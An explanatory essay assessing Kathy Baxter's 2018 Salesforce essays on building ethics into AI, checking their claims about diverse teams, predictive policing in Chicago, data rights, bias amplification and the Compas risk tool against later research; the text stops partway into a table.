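# Kathy Baxter's "How to Build Ethics into AI" (2018): what the essays advised, and what Salesforce did

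## What are the essays, and how did they come to be written?

*How to Build Ethics into AI* (2018) is a pair of essays by Kathy Baxter, then a user-experience researcher at Salesforce, a San Francisco company that sells software for managing sales, marketing and customer service. The essays set out twelve steps a company can take to keep its artificial intelligence from offending or harming people. Baxter published Part I on 27 March 2018 and Part II on 2 April, both in Salesforce UX, a publication on the blogging platform Medium. A podcast episode from that June, The Human Show's *Kathy Baxter, Research Architect Salesforce* (2018), links to them there. They are now on Salesforce's own blog.

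Baxter wrote for anyone who designs or builds AI, at any company and in any job. The essays mention Salesforce only briefly. Part I quotes the chief executive, Marc Benioff, on wanting to "do well and do good", and mentions work inside the company on building ethics into Einstein, the brand Salesforce gave in 2016 to the AI features in its software. Neither essay is company policy or contains a commitment that an outsider could later check. Comparing Salesforce's conduct with the essays therefore means judging it against an employee's published advice, which is a looser standard than a promise.

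### Baxter before the essays

Baxter came to AI from psychology. According to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Kathy Baxter*, her degrees from the Georgia Institute of Technology are in applied psychology and in engineering psychology, the study of how people and machines fit together. Business Insider's *How Salesforce's AI ethics chief pitched her own job* (2019) says that Baxter joined Oracle in 1998, later spent a decade at Google, and moved to Salesforce in 2015. Baxter also worked at eBay. User-experience researchers watch and interview people who use a product, then tell the team building it where it fails them. Baxter co-wrote a textbook on these methods, *Understanding Your Users*, and the influence of this work shows in the essays, which very often recommend asking the people affected.

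By Baxter's account, her interest in ethics dates from 2016. Benioff had announced that Salesforce would become an "AI first" company, and Baxter was working on Service Cloud, its customer-service product, whose first AI feature was to be a chatbot. That year Microsoft put a chatbot named Tay on Twitter. Tay learned from the people who wrote to it. Trolls sent it racist messages, it began producing its own, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. On the Salesforce Developer Podcast's *Ethical AI with Kathy Baxter* (2023), Baxter recalled her reaction as "Oh God, how do we not do that?" She read about how toxic language gets into such systems and passed what she learned to the product team. Then she approached the user researchers on other Einstein products to discuss what harm their products might do. She did this for about 18 months alongside her regular job.

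The Female Quotient's undated profile, *Kathy Baxter*, gives a grander account, in which Baxter's early warnings about people manipulating chatbots started a company-wide movement and eventually led to Salesforce's Office of Ethical and Humane Use, which reviews products and sets rules for customers. Both accounts date from years after the events. Baxter's own is more modest and more specific, and is probably the better guide. Oddly, neither essay mentions Tay. The misbehaving bot in Part II is Inspirobot, which generated inspirational quotations that tended to be nihilistic.

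Baxter wrote the essays before she became Salesforce's AI ethicist, a job that did not yet exist. In VentureBeat's *Why Salesforce's Kathy Baxter says DE&I efforts aren't nearly enough* (2021), she said she pitched the full-time role to Richard Socher, then chief scientist, in August 2018, four months after Part II. Benioff agreed, and she had the job six days later. Salesforce's own history, *How Salesforce Infuses Ethics into its AI* (2020), gives only the year 2018 for the job description she wrote for herself. VentureBeat's introduction to the interview puts the pitch in 2016, which Baxter's answer contradicts. The titles she used in 2018 fit the later date. The Human Show introduced her as a "Research Architect" in June, and by November she was speaking as Architect of Ethical AI Practice.

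Baxter first approached Socher in person in April, within weeks of the essays, after he hadn't replied to her emails about the work. She recalled on the Salesforce Developer Podcast that she waited for him behind a cement pillar at a small conference where he was to give the closing talk, and gave him a three-minute pitch when he arrived. He asked whether she had thought of doing this full-time. She doesn't mention the essays in that story. They may have helped, but she credits her persistence and a company culture that lets people turn work they have already started into a job.

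### Three stages, twelve steps

Baxter divides the work into three stages. Part I covers the first two and Part II the third.

1. **Create an ethical culture:** build a diverse team; cultivate an ethical mindset; conduct a social-systems analysis, meaning a study of the people and institutions a system will affect, which starts by asking whether to build it at all.
2. **Be transparent:** understand your values; give users control of their data; take feedback.
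3. **Remove exclusion:** understand the factors involved; prevent dataset bias; prevent association bias; prevent confirmation bias; prevent automation bias; mitigate interaction bias.

Each step has a one-sentence instruction, followed by an incident from the news and a few paragraphs of explanation and advice. Under "Build a diverse team", for example, the instruction is to recruit people of varied backgrounds. The incident is Apple's HealthKit, which could track blood alcohol but not menstruation when it was released in 2014. The advice includes asking a wider range of colleagues and users for feedback if the team cannot hire.

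Most of the incidents are failures. For "Understand your values", however, Baxter cites only the fear that voice assistants are always listening, and for "Cultivate an ethical mindset", only a remark by Uber's chief executive that whistleblowers had forced the company to change. The cases come from consumer technology, lending, policing and the courts, and none involves Salesforce.

### How a model learns, and how it goes wrong

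A machine-learning model gets its rules from examples instead of from a programmer. Suppose a company wants to score sales leads, the people who might buy something. Its engineers gather records of past leads, each with some details about the person and whether a sale followed. A training program gives each detail a weight, predicts the outcomes, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between its predictions and what happened. The finished model then scores new people. The procedure doesn't distinguish what causes sales from what merely tends to accompany them.

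Salesforce learned this from one of its first AI features, a lead-scoring model. When the team added explanations of why a lead looked good, they found that the strongest predictor was the first name John. Baxter told the story on the Salesforce Developer Podcast and attributed the result to the data, which held far more men than women, and John was the most common man's name. A surplus of men would not be enough to make the name predictive, so Johns must also have been more common among the successful leads than among the others. The team removed first and last names from the model.

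The name John was a *proxy variable*, a data field that stands in for a sensitive one, here gender. The usual American example is the ZIP code. Because of redlining, the old practice of refusing mortgages in Black neighbourhoods, where people live still correlates with their race, so a lender that deletes race from its records but keeps ZIP codes still has much of the same information. Whether a proxy does harm depends on the decision it is used for. In Salesforce's example, a college that must admit in-state students has a good reason to look at ZIP codes, but a bank that uses them to decide on loans may end up discriminating by race.

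*Bias* here means a skew in data or in a model's outputs that, unlike ordinary error, systematically treats some groups worse than others. It can enter through the choice of examples, the labels people attach to them, or the algorithm that learns from them. Baxter calls finding and correcting bias in all of these places "removing exclusion."

A *false positive* is a case that a system flags wrongly, such as a person it rates as high-risk who does not reoffend. A *false negative* is a case it should have flagged but missed. Baxter warns in Part I that a 1% error rate looks excellent to a statistician but can be a disaster for the 1%. The warning could be stronger, because a system with that error rate can be wrong about half the people it flags. For example, if 100 of 10,000 people will reoffend, and the system errs 1% of the time on both those who will and those who won't, it flags 99 of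 the 100 who will and 99 of the 9,900 who won't. It is wrong about 100 people, or 1% of the total, but 99 of the 198 people it flags would not have reoffended.

An overall error rate also doesn't show whom the errors affect. Critics make this complaint about Compas, software that some American courts use to predict reoffending. In Part II, Baxter cites a finding by the news organisation ProPublica that Compas was more likely to wrongly rate Black defendants as high-risk, and more likely to wrongly rate white defendants as low-risk.

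### What "research-based" means

Both essays carry the subtitle "Research-based recommendations to keep humanity in AI". Baxter drew her advice from published studies, newspaper investigations, technical guides and other companies' design guidelines, and she reports no experiments of her own. Her later biographies, including the World Economic Forum's, use the more accurate phrase "research-informed".

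Baxter kept reading about AI ethics after writing the essays. Salesforce's *Ethics in AI research papers and articles*, a list she calls "obsessively curated", was last updated in January 2024. It puts academic papers, reports by governments and non-profits, and press stories on one long page. The essays draw on the same kinds of sources.

Baxter draws on two sources in particular. For social-systems analysis, she relies on Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, scholars of the social and legal effects of technology, and quotes their suggestion that the makers of a predictive policing system should weigh police data against what the neighbourhood's residents report. The last five of the twelve steps cover five kinds of bias, a scheme Baxter credits in Part II to a Medium post by Microsoft's Inclusive Design Team.

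Part I reminds companies operating in the European Union of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its rules on letting people download and delete their data. The regulation began to apply on 25 May 2018, about eight weeks after the essay came out, so this advice was about to become a legal duty for many readers.

Some steps have stronger evidence than others. Some of the technical advice in Part II draws on work by researchers who built corrections and measured their effects, such as methods for reducing gender bias in image recognition. The diversity step cites six sources on how diverse teams perform. For the ethical mindset and the social-systems analysis, Baxter gives an incident and a judgement about what might have prevented it. She names no company that took either step and measured what changed. The advice isn't necessarily wrong, but much of what is called "research-based"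 is informed opinion.

### Early reception

The essays' first audience was mostly people in Baxter's profession and Salesforce customers. The Human Show, a podcast about social scientists in industry, listed both essays in June 2018 beside a conversation on chatbots, Einstein and bias. The Salesforce Admins Podcast, which the company makes for the people who run its software, covered the three stages in order in an episode called *Build Ethics into AI with Kathy Baxter*. The episode page has no date, but it lists Baxter as a "User Research Architect", so the recording predates her ethics job. In the episode, Baxter said that a company like Salesforce has to think about its "customers' customers", who never chose its software and may not know that it is being used on them. The essays leave this point mostly implicit.

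In November Baxter spoke at a breakfast for San Francisco's user-experience community. The host's write-up, AnswerLab's *Beyond Bias* (2018), still introduced her as best known for the textbook, though "rapidly becoming known" for AI ethics. A line from Part I, "Ethics is a mindset, not a checklist", reappears in the Admins episode and in ITPro's *AI bias must be tackled to avoid it 'unknowingly' harming people*, a report on a panel at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference.

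The essays received modest attention in a field that was getting crowded. In *What We Really Mean When We Say Ethics*, slides for a 2019 design conference, Molly Steenson counted more than 9,430 news articles on AI and ethics since the start of 2018, against 3,878 in 2017 and 311 in 2011. She credited Baxter for a tally of at least 50 ethics frameworks, toolkits, codes and oaths, not for the essays. With that many guides available, it would take direct testimony to show that a particular company changed its practices because of Baxter's.

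Baxter's colleagues at Salesforce were slow to act on her message. On Radical AI's *What do you need to know about AI Ethics*, a podcast from late 2020, she described filling her first talks around the company with the most awful cases she could find. People gasped, told her the presentation was amazing, and did nothing. When she followed up, teams answered that they made sales and customer-service software and had nothing to do with parole decisions or predictive policing. The essays rely on the same kinds of cases. Baxter concluded that ethics training has to be about the product a team is building and the job each person does. Part I is already partly tailored to people's jobs, with separate questions for product managers, researchers, designers and data scientists.

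## What did Part I advise about culture, users and openness, and does it hold up?

### Diverse teams

The first step in Part I concerns hiring. Baxter argues that people of similar backgrounds form an echo chamber and make products that are biased or lack features. She suggests that Apple would probably have noticed that HealthKit lacked menstrual tracking if the team had included more women, or any.

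Baxter was guessing about who was on that team. Women made up about 30% of Apple's employees, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple iOS 9 HealthKit will track duration and intensity of menstrual cycles*, but that figure doesn't show how many of them worked on health software. Her guess is still reasonable, because someone who would have used period tracking could have noticed it was missing without doing any research. The Independent's *Apple's Health data app gets period tracking* recounts that Apple added the feature in 2015, after some critics had blamed the omission on a lack of diversity. Outsiders saw the problem readily, which also supports Baxter's fallback of asking a wider range of colleagues and users.

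Baxter also claims that including more women, especially in top management, "results in higher profits". This is a causal claim, but the large studies of the time mostly measured correlation. Noland, Moran and Kotschwar (2016), in *Is Gender Diversity Profitable?*, compared 21,980 companies in 91 countries and found higher profit margins where women held more leadership posts. They urged caution because all their data came from a single year. They found no benefit from having a female chief executive or from legal quotas for women on boards. Women executives may raise profits, but profitable companies may also have more time and money to recruit them, and a good company culture could lead to both the promotions and the profits.

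Later reviewers looked for studies that could separate these explanations and found few. Sieweke, Hentschel and colleagues reviewed 64 studies of leadership diversity and company performance, published between 1994 and 2023, in *The business case for demographic diversity in strategic leadership teams* (2024). They judged that only seven had plausibly identified a cause. Five of the seven dealt with gender. Most of those five found no effect on performance, and the rest were split between positive and negative effects.

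Sekou Bermiss, Jeremiah Green and John Hand tested whether the make-up of executive teams at S&P 500 companies predicted the next year's financial results. They found links about as often as chance would produce them, for both gender and race, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Diverse Leadership Teams Produce Better Performance?* McKinsey, whose reports had done much to popularise the business case for diversity, replied that it stood by its findings and had always described them as correlation. Wu (2025), in *Board gender diversity and firm performance*, reports a negative effect of female directors across 40 countries, which was weaker where public institutions work well. Wu used a statistical method that Sieweke and colleagues often found misapplied, so the negative result deserves the same suspicion as the positive ones.

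The evidence on ordinary working teams supports Baxter a little more. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, combined 615 reports and found a positive average correlation, but it was below 0.1, so diversity accounts for less than 1% of the variation in performance. The link was stronger for complex or creative tasks, and designing an AI product is usually both. Even so, a company that hires for diversity because it expects higher profits will probably be disappointed, and Bermiss worries that it will then drop the policy.

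None of these studies looked at biased software, which is what Baxter most wants a diverse team to prevent. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied it in *Biased Programmers?* (2020). They asked about 400 machine-learning engineers, most from a university bootcamp and the rest freelancers, to predict people's scores on a maths test from the biographical details on a job application. Each engineer's program then made predictions for 20,000 new people, and the researchers compared the resulting 8.2 million predictions with the true scores. They also fed in pairs of candidates who differed only in gender, to see whether the prediction changed.

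The engineers were randomly assigned to four groups. The first received training data with a realistic flaw, which was that the people in it were not a representative sample. The second received data without the flaw. The third received the flawed data and a simple reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the flawed data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for unrepresentative samples.

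Better data made the most difference to the engineers' predictions. It made them less biased, and about a third of that improvement came from engineers working harder, since effort helped more when the data were good. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people who scored low on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing their scatter rather than their bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most did not understand it, and their programs turned out worse than those of engineers who had seen only the reminder.

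Diversity also helped because a man's program and a woman's tended to make mistakes about different people, so averaging their scores reduced the error. Two men's programs tended to make the same mistakes, which averaging left in place. For example, if two men's programs both score a candidate 6 points too high, their average is also 6 points too high. If a woman's program scores the same candidate 2 points too low, averaging it with one of the men's cuts the error to 2 points.

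The engineers worked alone, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a colleague objects in a meeting. Only about 5% of them were Black or Latino, too few to say much about those groups. They were also predicting test scores, whereas Baxter's argument is strongest for decisions like what a health app should track. Still, a company worried about a biased model would do better to spend its first money on the data than to rely on its engineers' backgrounds.

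### A mindset or a checklist

Baxter bases her second step on the idea that ethics is a mindset, not a checklist. She wants employees to challenge one another in product reviews and daily meetings, with questions suited to their jobs. Part I has product managers ask what a false positive or a false negative would cost the business. Researchers ask whom the system will affect and how people might abuse or break it. Designers look for the assumptions in their defaults, and data scientists ask how optimising a model in a particular way will affect the people it scores. To support this habit, she suggests courses, in-house support groups and equality audits.

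Mindset and checklist are less opposed than the slogan suggests, because a set of questions that each profession asks at each review is already most of a checklist. Research on checklists supports using both. In a 2020 study summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Michael Madaio and three colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners. They asked how teams handled fairness problems, what people wanted or feared from a checklist, and how their organisations might use one. They concluded that a checklist could turn informal habits into a regular process and strengthen the position of employees who were already raising problems on their own. They also recognised that no procedure can settle a conflict of values. Baxter is right that a company can tick every box and still do harm, but a company without a procedure relies on somebody remembering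 to raise problems before a launch and being brave enough to do so.

She also warns that appointing a chief ethics officer does not prevent ethical mistakes, because no one person can be responsible for everyone's conduct. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study by Sanna Ali and colleagues, found further problems among technology workers with ethics jobs. Product launches took priority over the workers' concerns. Companies rewarded what they could measure, and ethics is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships these workers depended on. People who raised problems often did so at some risk to their careers, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

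Given that finding, a point Baxter makes in one sentence deserves more space. She writes that when employees are dissatisfied with the answers to their ethical questions, there needs to be a mechanism for resolving the matter, but she does not describe one. Her own example, the whistleblowers at Uber, suggests why it is needed, since employees usually turn to whistleblowing after internal routes have failed. A working mechanism would need rules on who hears the objection, whether that person can stop a release, how soon the employee gets an answer and what protects the employee from retaliation. Without such rules, staff who are told to ask "Is this the right thing to do?" bear the risk of asking.

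### Chicago's list

Baxter's cautionary example for social-systems analysis is the Chicago police department's Strategic Subject List, which ranked people thought likely to be involved in gun violence. She writes that the programme failed to reduce crime but led police to target certain people for arrest. The evidence comes from *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), an evaluation of the list's first version by the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

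For each person with an arrest record, that version simply counted how many people arrested alongside them had later become homicide victims, and how many victims were one step further removed. It covered five years and gave recent links more weight. The score estimated the person's risk of being killed. In March 2013 the police put 426 people on the list and told district commanders to act on it, with almost no guidance on how. In most districts, officers just made more contact with the people named. At more than two-thirds of the management presentations the RAND team observed, nobody mentioned the list.

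Saunders and colleagues compared the 426 with similar people who were not on the list. People on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or a homicide. Of the 405 people killed in Chicago over the following year, three were on the list. Homicides fell by about four a month after the programme began. But the researchers found similar drops when they pretended it had begun several months earlier, so the decline was already under way.

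Baxter's claim about arrests needs qualifying. People on the list were 2.88 times as likely as their matched counterparts to be arrested for a shooting, but that figure compares nine people with five. Their overall chance of arrest was not significantly higher. The police told the researchers that after a shooting they looked for suspects on the list, even though the software was meant to identify possible victims. That use of the list is more troubling than the arrest figures.

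The programme then grew. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), everyone arrested in the previous four years received a score, 399,412 people by July 2018. This included people arrested for minor, non-violent offences, but not gunshot victims who had no arrest record. Arrests counted even if a court had acquitted the person. The scores were not updated from August 2016 until January 2019. Every sworn officer could look them up, and some reached prosecutors and the county sheriff. One district commander believed that about 95% of the people scored were gang members or associates, but police records confirmed 16.3% as members. When RAND published its evaluation of version 1, the police announced that they were already using version 5, and nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5.

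Chicago shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, about a year and a half after Baxter's essay. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024) attributes the closure to investigations that found the tool inaccurate, ineffective and racially biased. The end of federal funding probably mattered too. The department had received $3.8 million in grants for its models, the grant period ended that September, and the inspector general found no plan for continuing without the money. RAND's discouraging results had been public for three years when the programme closed.

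Baxter recommends studying the affected community first-hand or consulting an oversight body, in addition to Crawford and Calo's idea of checking police data with residents. (Crawford and Calo write of "heat maps", but the Chicago list ranked people, not places.) No one tried this in Chicago, so whether it would have helped is a matter of judgement. But such a study looks for the kinds of problems that arose there, which better mathematics would not have fixed. Asking commanders what they would do with a name would have exposed the lack of a plan. Asking residents how a police visit would feel might have shown that a warning to a potential victim looks much like the surveillance of a suspect.

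Anyone who asks, as Baxter does, whether to build a system at all should also ask what people will do if nobody builds it. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compares software that predicts crime in Baltimore with the older practice of sending patrols to known hot spots. In the simulations, both methods suffered from feedback loops, in which police record more crime where they patrol more and then patrol there again. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate in the short term, but it amplified bias faster. A city that rejects the software as unfair may therefore keep a method that also creates feedback loops.

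Baxter also wants teams to ask who benefits and who is harmed. For example, a city that scores 100,000 people and wrongly flags 1,000 of them can truthfully report an error rate of 1%. But if 500 of those errors fall on one neighbourhood of 10,000 people, the error rate there is 5%, compared with about 0.6% for everyone else. People in the neighbourhood are then nine times as likely to be wrongly flagged. To find this difference, a team has to count errors separately for each group, which requires knowing who belongs to which.

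### Values and data

The transparency half of Part I begins with trade-offs. Voice assistants are useful because they anticipate what people want, and people distrust them for the same reason. Baxter asks companies to make the trade-off explicit to everyone affected, but does not say which value should take priority. Her example is an AI security system that reduces people's privacy. If the company lists privacy among its values, all its employees, its customers and the public should know about the compromise. If it hides the compromise for fear of bad publicity, she doubts that privacy is really one of its values.

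This is a good test, and it takes little effort because a team can apply it before writing any code. It works less well for people who have no choice. A shopper who reads that a store's cameras use facial recognition can go elsewhere, but a tenant whose landlord installs the same cameras learns about the trade-off and still has to accept it. Openness lets people object, but whether their objection changes anything depends on the other steps.

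Baxter next advises companies to let people see, correct, download and delete the data held about them. If a company has anonymised the data so that individuals cannot find their own records, it should explain what it collects and let them opt out. If the product cannot work without the data, the company should say so. She adds that the data must be able to describe people accurately, which privacy policies tend to overlook. A form that allows only two genders and one racial background will record some people wrongly, even if they have the right to correct their data.

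Her example fits the advice poorly. She reports that Google had received 2.4 million "right to be forgotten" requests since 2014 and had complied with 43.3% of them. People make these requests to get a search engine to stop listing pages that someone else published, which is different from asking a company to delete data it has collected about its own users. A low compliance rate is also not necessarily a failing, because some of the requests, as she notes, come from politicians and government agencies, and the public may have good reason to see what those requesters want hidden.

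The essay leaves out that any influence a person's record had on a trained model remains after the company deletes the record. To remove that influence, the company would have to retrain the model or take other steps.

### Contesting what the system infers

Baxter's last step in Part I is to let people give feedback on the inferences that AI systems make about them. People can usually check facts about themselves, but an inference such as "high risk of default" is harder to dispute, because it is a prediction and the person may never learn that it exists. Baxter points to the three American credit bureaus, whose reports lenders use to judge borrowers. People cannot opt out of the bureaus' data collection, and correcting a mistake takes great effort. She adds that the people such systems hurt most are often the least able to complain, for instance because they have no internet access to check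 a report.

The Chicago police would describe only some of the factors behind the scores on their list, and they did not reveal the model or let anyone on the list challenge the factors or the data, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on a 2016 New York Times report.

Baxter argues that feedback also improves the model. Lending offers a good reason to think so, though she doesn't give it. A bank finds out when a borrower fails to repay, but not when an applicant it refused would have repaid. Appeals are one of the few ways to uncover those mistaken refusals. But if mostly confident, well-connected applicants appeal, the corrections will favour them. To learn about its errors, a bank would also have to review a random sample of refusals, whether or not the applicants had complained.

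She then suggests that a bank that turns many people away could instead offer them very small loans, gain loyal customers and help them become creditworthy. The essay gives no evidence for this business idea. Whether it helps the borrowers depends on the interest rate and how many of them really were poor risks.

Baxter writes that the EU requires a human to check AI decisions with serious consequences and to have the option of overriding them. This is roughly the default under Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. But a company may fully automate such a decision if the person explicitly consents, if a contract with the person makes it necessary, or if EU or national law allows it. If the company relies on consent or a contract, it must let the person obtain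 human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A computer may therefore be able to refuse a loan by itself, with a human reviewing the case only if the applicant asks.

The EU's Court of Justice has since strengthened these rights. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. An agency can therefore no longer escape the rule merely because a bank formally makes the decision. In February 2025, the court ruled that an Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract because of an automated credit check was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula was not enough.

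In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that companies could use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is closer to what Baxter described. It requires the makers of high-risk systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness, to design them so that a human overseer can disregard or reverse the output. Those duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

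Baxter saw that someone reviewing a single rejected application may find nothing wrong with the decision, because discrimination often shows only when someone compares many decisions, such as those on otherwise similar Black and white applicants. These rulings do not solve that problem. The Austrian customer can now find out why the system refused her, but not whether it refuses people like her more often than others.

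## What did Part II advise about bias, and does it hold up?

### Switching factors on and off

Part II begins with lending apps that decide on loans using data from the applicant's phone, which may include where they go each day, how they punctuate text messages and how many of their contacts have last names. Baxter writes that smokers and late-night internet users are bad at repaying loans. Applicants usually don't know the app collects this data, because the permission is buried in the terms of service. She advises builders to switch each factor on and off and see whether the recommendation changes. For systems with no list of factors to switch, she points to Google researchers who in 2015 had an image-recognition program generate pictures of a barbell to learn which features it relied on.

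This is useful advice, and close to how Salesforce discovered that its lead-scoring model favoured people called John. But the method can miss factors that overlap. Suppose an app records both an applicant's neighbourhood and the mast their phone connects to at night. An engineer who removes the neighbourhood and retrains the model will see almost no change, because the mast provides nearly the same information, and may conclude that the neighbourhood never mattered. To find the effect, the engineer has to know that the two factors overlap and remove both. The test also shows only whether a factor affects the decision, not whether it should. Late-night internet use may be a sign of a chaotic life or of a night shift, and the lender can't find out which by removing it from the model.

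### Five kinds of bias

The other five steps come from the Microsoft post *How to recognize exclusion in AI*, by Chou, Murillo and Ibars. Microsoft's *In Pursuit of Inclusive AI* gives the full definitions, each with a story about children. Baxter kept the five names but changed some of their meanings.

Dataset bias means that the data leave out some groups or overrepresent others. Baxter's example is a Google search for "3 black teens", which returned mostly mug shots, while "3 white teens" returned mostly stock photos. Her remedies include changing how the team samples its data, and cost-sensitive learning, which makes some errors count for more during training. With 900 examples from one group and 100 from another, a team could count each error on the smaller group nine times as much. Such remedies can appear to remove more bias than they do. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints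 Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the usual measures showed parity. A disparity of about 10% remained when they checked against audit studies, in which researchers send employers matched applications from different groups.

Association bias occurs when the data contain a stereotype that the model repeats or magnifies. For example, Google Translate turned gender-neutral Turkish pronouns into "he" beside "doctor" and "she" beside "nurse". Baxter advises teams to look for stereotypes in their data and labels, edit them, and keep checking for them if the system continues to learn.

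Microsoft uses "confirmation bias" to mean personalisation that keeps offering people what they, or others like them, have already chosen, such as a shopping site recommending things the customer has just bought. Baxter extends the term to Compas and recommends finding the factors that cause the bias and removing them. Compas fits the term only loosely, because ProPublica's findings concern unequal errors, whereas a self-fulfilling prophecy would require the score itself to make people more likely to reoffend, for example by keeping them in jail until they lose their jobs.

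Baxter uses "automation bias" to mean imposing the values of the makers or the majority on everyone else. Her example is a beauty contest judged by AI, in which nearly all the winners were white. She suggests asking users whether they would make the same judgements as the system, and changing the data, labels or algorithm if they would not. Most researchers use the term for people's tendency to trust a machine too much, and so does Salesforce's *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (2025). The two problems need different remedies. More varied training data won't stop an employee from approving whatever appears on the screen, and a team could complete Baxter's step without considering that risk.

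Interaction bias arises when people influence a system through their use of it, sometimes on purpose. Baxter cites Inspirobot, although its creator blamed material the bot found on the web. Microsoft gives a clearer example, in which people feed a chatbot racist language so that it will repeat it. Baxter's remedy is a "pre-mortem", in which a team works out how people could abuse the system and what harm would follow. The team then adds checks where it can and prepares to repair the damage where it can't. This advice is among the most practical in the essay because it needs no special data and a team can follow it before launch.

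### The cooking photographs

To show how models magnify stereotypes, Baxter writes that a set of photographs had 33% more women than men in its cooking scenes, and that an algorithm amplified the bias to 68%. The figures come from *Men Also Like Shopping*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), who trained a model to identify the activity in a photograph and who was doing it. In the training pictures of cooking, the cook was a man in 33% and a woman in 67%. On new pictures, the model identified the cook as a man in 16% of cooking scenes and a woman in 84%.

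The essay's percentages are therefore women's share minus men's, in percentage points, or roughly 67 minus 33 in the training pictures and 84 minus 16 in the model's answers. Baxter's wording, which follows the paper's own summary, understates the imbalance, since women outnumbered men about two to one in the pictures and more than five to one in the answers. But cooking was an extreme case. The average exaggeration across all 212 activities was about 5 points, compared with 17 for cooking, and fewer than half the activities showed any.

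Baxter blames discriminative models, which sort things into categories, rather than generative models, which learn to produce new examples. Her explanation has some merit, because training for accuracy rewards exaggeration. If a picture is too blurred to show whether the cook is a man or a woman, a model that always answers "woman" will be right 67% of the time, while a model that answers "woman" at random for 67% of such pictures will be right only about 56% of the time.

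But Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) found in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* that exaggeration isn't inevitable. They inverted some pictures to create two artificial groups, which let them control how closely group and category went together. Models exaggerated the link mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the category. When the category was easier, they weakened the link early in training. Model size and the amount of data also affected how much the models exaggerated. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) compares five image generators with the American workforce and finds that they also exaggerated, almost always showing a larger male majority in mostly male occupations.

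Baxter recommends the correction that Zhao and colleagues devised. Their program compares the model's ratio of men to women for each activity with the ratio in the training data. If the two differ by more than five points, the program slightly lowers the scores of the overused answer and runs the model again, up to 100 times. This reduced the average exaggeration by 40.5% with almost no loss of accuracy. For cooking, however, the share of men rose only from 16% to 20%. Even complete success would only have restored the imbalance in the training photographs, where 33% of the people cooking were men.

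A simpler repair worked better on a second set of photographs from the same study. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found that the model labelled 75.6% of the people in that set as men, when 71.2% were. They adjusted the score threshold for labelling someone a man until the two shares matched. The average exaggeration fell from 4 points to 0.1, whereas Zhao and colleagues had reduced it only to 2.1. They also found a flaw in the original measure. It counted ovens as biased towards men because men were 56% of the people pictured with them, even though men were about 71% of the people in the whole set. A team that finds such exaggeration should try this adjustment first. If its product doesn't need to predict anyone's gender, the team can avoid that kind of error altogether by leaving the prediction out.

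### Compas

Baxter cites a study in which untrained people recruited online predicted reoffending about as well as Compas did. She says the people were 67% accurate using six factors and Compas was 65% accurate using 157. The accuracies are right, but both factor counts are wrong. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who ran the study, showed people seven facts about each defendant and counted 137 for Compas, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing* lists the seven as sex, age, the charge, its degree and three tallies of earlier offences.

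The software's maker, Northpointe, by then trading as equivant, also disputed the figure of 137 items. It replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score has "six inputs only" and that most of the other items assess what a defendant needs. If that is correct, the study compared seven facts with six and provides little evidence about whether more data improve a prediction.

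The claim that ordinary people do as well as the software has held up only in part. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, with people right 64% of the time and Compas 65%. But algorithms did better on three other sets of cases. In predicting violent reoffending, Compas was right 89% of the time. People were right 83% of the time if they learned after each answer whether it was correct, and 60% if they did not. Judges rarely get immediate feedback. Only 11% of these defendants were rearrested for violence, however, so predicting that nobody would be would also have been right 89% of the time. The algorithms were also better at ranking people by risk.

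The evidence about race comes from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which checked what happened to 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, over two years. Among defendants the police did not arrest again, Compas had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those the police did arrest again, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Baxter writes that Compas led to longer sentences and denials of parole. ProPublica's figures can't show that, because they cover pretrial scores and don't measure how judges used them.

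ProPublica also made a mistake in assembling its data. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), this raised the apparent rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. Bechtel and Lowenkamp, criminal-justice researchers, argued that the statistics were faulty and showed no racial bias in Compas. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Northpointe argued in its defence that a flag was equally reliable for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's own figures roughly support this, since 63% of the flagged Black defendants and 59% of the flagged white defendants were arrested again.

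### Why the error rates differ

ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, and 200 of the 1,000 in another. In each group, a tool flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. It then wrongly flags 20% of the people who won't reoffend in the first group (100 of 500), but only 5% in the second (40 of 800).

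| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
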